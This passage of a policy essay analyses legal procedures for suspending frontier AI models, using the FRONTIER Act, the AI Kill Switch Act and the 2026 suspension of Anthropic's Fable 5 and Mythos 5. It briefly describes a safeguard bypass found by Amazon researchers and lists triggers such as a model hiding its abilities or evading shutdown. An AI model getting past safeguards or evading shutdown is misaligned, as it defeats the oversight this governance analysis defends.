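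| Objections needed to block | Unsafe applications stopped without pressure | Unsafe applications stopped under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 92% |
| Two | 99.3% | 66% |
| Three | 94.2% | 32% |

Pressure on reviewers weakens the three-objection rule most because the rule needs several people to object to the same model. A deciding body that suspects pressure therefore has a reason to require fewer objections than the number calculated for honest reviewers.

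Having reviewers submit sealed written votes at the same time could also reduce the pressure on them, since nobody could see who was holding out. The deciding body could publish the reasons for an objection at once but withhold the reviewer's name until the case is over. Governments and elected officials should not get this protection, since secret votes would let them avoid responsibility, as abstentions did over GM crops. For employees, the AI Office's anonymous inbox is useful because officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

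Officials can also defeat an objection by leaving it unanswered. They might ask for more information each time the deadline approaches, or close the objection without explanation. A rule could allow only one such request, require written reasons for closing an objection, and block the model's release until officials reply.

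## Suspending a model and lifting the suspension

Once the invented model is on sale, it does about 2,740 tasks a day. Within 11 days, customers have used it more times than the developer did in its 30,000 test runs, including on networks that nobody thought to reproduce for testing. If the tests missed a danger, the first evidence may well come from a customer. Whoever certifies a model therefore needs a way to suspend it, sometimes within hours. An official who acts that fast will sometimes be wrong, so the developer needs a quick way to challenge the order.

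Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act details such a procedure. It would give the first decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would leave it to a judge.

### What the Secretary could order

The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Secretary emergency power over the training and internal use of models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, as well as their release. This power applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including developers too small to need a licensed verifier.

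An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. It could bar only certain customers, uses or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary might bar the invented model from networks with unlogged backup links but let it run elsewhere. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by making a small change and renaming the model.

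The order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and joins them in the forbidden activity. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and was running a private copy. Once a model's weights have been released for download, a suspension may come too late to do much good.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." An official could argue that the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is in use, even if the catastrophe may be years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" has to add something to "catastrophic risk." After *Loper Bright*, a judge would probably decide between these readings without deferring to the department.

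### From the first order to the first renewal

Suppose the Act is in force, the invented model is large enough to be covered, and it appears from customers' logs to break into computers at five times the limit. If one break-in in 1,000 spreads, there is about a 4% chance of a $2 billion loss in the next 30 days. Suppose the Secretary decides that this risk is enough to suspend the model. The table's dates are invented, but the intervals come from the bill.

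| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the developer asked on the last day |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
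| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the danger exists. The Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow that. In that case, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly offer that chance afterwards. The bill sets no minimum time for the repair, so officials could claim that a single afternoon was enough.

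The order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the time allowed for compliance and the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. A low standard makes sense in the first weeks, since by the earlier calculation even a 3% suspicion can justify suspending this model. A more serious weakness is that the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, judges the Secretary's own order.

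The developer gains by asking early. A request made on March 1 must be decided by March 31, and the provisional order lapses within seven days of the decision, by April 7 at the latest.

If the Secretary never decides the hearing, the order still ends on April 15. The Secretary can't issue a final order while a request is pending, or a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. Missed deadlines therefore favor the developer, which keeps officials from suspending a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But an overworked department could also let a dangerous model return without having judged it.

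A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, if the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk has passed.

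Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, as much as the hypothetical model earns in a year. A person who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary must publish redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but need not publish provisional orders. Customers of the hypothetical model might therefore lose access to it for 45 days without ever learning the official reason.

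### Acting without the technical office

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who heads the office with the relevant specialists, but can act against their advice. This makes one official clearly responsible and avoids delay. Requiring the two to agree would also be a weak protection, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary.

Still, whether a model can carry out a certain attack is a technical question, and a Secretary with a political motive could ignore the people best able to answer it. Requiring the Secretary to respond to the Under Secretary's opinion would be better than giving the Under Secretary a veto. The Under Secretary could write a short opinion within a few days, and the Secretary would have to send it to Congress with a written response. As the bill stands, Congress would receive the order, its basis and any technical assessment, but not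 necessarily the Under Secretary's opinion.

Before making the finding required for a final order, the Secretary must apply any methods the department has published for judging such risks. If the department has published none, the Secretary needs no technical assessment. This exception is useful when a new kind of danger appears before anyone has agreed how to measure it. But the bill sets no deadline for publishing methods, so the Secretary has an incentive to publish none and keep more freedom.

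The department may have had 45 days to study the model by the time of a final order, so Congress could reasonably require an assessment in every case. If no accepted method exists, the officials could explain in the assessment what they relied on instead.

### Forty-five days without a court

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except for some constitutional claims. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear a challenge. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary and capricious. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

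The argument for delaying court review is that judges would otherwise have to rule on evidence the department had only begun to collect. A judge who lifted the order on March 5 could put a dangerous model back into thousands of networks. The 45-day limit and the hearing give the developer some protection in the meantime.

A provisional order can cause harm and expire before any judge sees it, because review remains barred if the Secretary lets the order lapse without issuing a final one. For the invented model, a mistaken order would cost customers about $3.7 million in lost benefits over 45 days, and a company about to launch a product could lose far more.

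The constitutional exception is also narrow. It covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its opinions would be challenging a particular order, so it might still have to wait.

Congress could let the court hear, after ten days, complaints that the Secretary gave no reasons, left out the criteria for lifting the order, or described a danger outside the Act's definition. A judge could decide these from the order itself, without weighing test results.

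### The AI Kill Switch Act

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the events that could trigger an order, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains which systems it covers.

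| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Under Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Events such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control, or a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown |
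| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including unreleased ones | Systems offered to others, with over $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Highest daily civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million | $20 million |

Section 8 assumes that the developer can stop its model. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the means to halt a model, cut off users and suspend risky uses, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records after an incident. Officials could slow a model down or limit access before ordering a full shutdown.

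Its lower damage threshold would let the government act after a serious but limited accident. But it would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that prompted it. A covered incident has to occur outside structured testing, and that attack began inside one of OpenAI's tests, with a model the company hadn't released. The revenue test could also leave out new models. If regulators applied it to each model separately, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and would be exempt during its first months on sale.

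Moving the power from Commerce to Homeland Security would do little to prevent political abuse, since the president can fire either secretary. Commerce has the government's main office for testing AI models, which is a good reason to leave the technical work there.

In November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus. He wants the bill passed before the new Congress convenes in January, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

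### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

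Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes tense calls between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts of what the report showed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and its results minor. Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem is disputed, and a hearing could have examined this using messages and sworn testimony.

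#### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a license "until further notice" to make either model available to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

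Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

The legal argument depended on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is doubtful. A user sends questions over the internet and receives answers, but never the model's weights or source code. Commerce's rules had treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology didn't count as receiving it. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But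 its rules don't treat releasing finished software to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that software.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had given the department.

#### The evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the order, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique described in the report involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

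Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes an outside cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI."

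The government gave a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's technical assessments came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other department had conducted a review and that the law didn't require one.

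The public evidence favors Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Commerce may have had secret intelligence about foreign users that would explain the order. Without a written finding, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce acted on such intelligence or on an exaggerated reading of Amazon's report.

#### Why the government lifted the order

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 he allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners and citing significant progress in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks." The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government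 had approved each organization that could use it.

On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He told the company in a letter that one reason was its agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

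Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extremely strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

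The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. These promises may improve safety, but they go well beyond fixing one bypass. An order with no end date gives officials considerable bargaining power, whether or not they mean to use it.

### June under the rules of section 8

Section 8 would have changed the paperwork more than the length of the suspension. The table assumes that Commerce had issued a provisional order on June 12 and that Anthropic had immediately asked for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

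| Date | What happened | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | A letter took effect at once, "until further notice" | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them; criteria for lifting the order |
| June 15 | Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials | The order in the hands of four congressional committees |
| June 26 | Commerce partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5 | An answer to the request to lift the order |
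| June 30 | Commerce lifted all the controls | A published decision with reasons |
| July 12 | Both models were back in use | A hearing decision |
| July 19 | – | The end of the provisional order, unless a final order had replaced it |

The actual suspension ended 12 days before a hearing decision would have been due. Under the Act, Anthropic might not have got its models back any sooner, but it would have known from the start what it had to fix and could have seen the government's evidence at the hearing. Legion LegalTech would have had to wait for a final order before arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers, and that order would probably never have come.

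Commerce might also have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. It would have needed to show a realistic way for Fable 5 to contribute to harm on the Act's scale, for example by giving help with a cyberweapon beyond what was publicly available. Anthropic would have pointed out that other public models could do the same work. That defense is less certain under the bill's wording, which excludes information available elsewhere only if the source isn't a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes GPT-5.5. Without this limit, a developer could excuse a dangerous ability by showing that a rival already sold a model with the same ability.

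The sponsors intended section 8 to prevent the government from using other powers in this way. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls it the exclusive means for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But in his letter, Lutnick gave foreign military use as his reason. A future Secretary could do the same and argue that section 8 didn't apply, leaving a judge to decide what the real reason was. Congress could prevent this by making section 8 cover any order that restricts a model because of what people might do with it.

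### A faster review with smaller remedies

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new agency with its own testers to handle emergencies (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A 72-hour review would be followed by a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or issue a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

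The remedy would depend on how serious the danger was. A narrow bypass might call for a repair and closer monitoring, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency shutdown. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have needed the repair but could have stayed in use.

Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only have to check one new claim against those results. That seems feasible for a claim like Amazon's, which came with a method others could repeat, but checking a suspicion that a model hides its aims would be harder. The agency would also need far more people, since CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

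Smaller remedies must be ones the developer can carry out. The June order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from other users. An order to block cybersecurity requests might have been easier to follow, because Fable 5 already had classifiers that did this.

Suspending a model suddenly can also do harm. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the suspended models might be running inside their sales systems and coding tools. If the invented model stopped halfway through repairing a hospital's network, it could leave the network worse than before. Unless the danger is immediate, the suspension order should allow time to finish or undo such work.

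### Deciding when to lift an order

The criteria for lifting a suspension order should name a result that the developer can produce and somebody else can check, such as "the new filter blocks the reported technique in 299 consecutive attempts", rather than a general standard such as "adequate safeguards". That many trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the filter's failure rate.

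Whether stopping 99% of failures is enough depends on who causes them. If a repair stops 99% of the invented model's accidental break-ins, their rate falls from 5 in 10,000 tasks to 5 in a million, far below the limit. But an attacker can keep trying to get past a filter. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that the few answers its classifier misses may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also looks for patterns of misuse. The criteria for deliberate attacks should therefore cover those other protections as well as the filter.

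Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. Officials could use it to choose between a repair and a suspension. But a public authority should set the baseline for added ability, because if the companies use the best tools already on sale, the standard will loosen every time one of them releases a stronger model.

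Lifting an emergency order also takes less evidence than certifying a model. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the invented model breaks in at five times the limit, and assume as before that a safe model never breaks in. The developer then completes 5,000 clean runs on realistic networks. A model at five times the limit would manage that about 8.2% of the time, so the probability of danger falls to

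0.082 / (0.082 + 1) ≈ 7.6%

That probability is below the earlier threshold for suspending the model if one break-in in 10,000 spreads (24%), but above the threshold if one in 1,000 does (3%). The Secretary should lift the order in the first case and keep it in the second. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability is about 0.7%, which is below both thresholds, so the Secretary should lift the order in either case.

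Those 10,000 runs are still well short of the 30,000 needed for certification. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for certificates, so the model would return to all its customers once the imminent danger had passed. A system with certificates could lift the emergency order but keep the certificate suspended, or limit the model to a few monitored customers, until the developer had repaired its safety case.

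The same arrangement could stop an emergency order from becoming a permanent ban. Section 8 does not limit the number of renewals. Congress could allow two, for up to 315 days in total including the provisional order, and then require an ordinary decision on the safety case.
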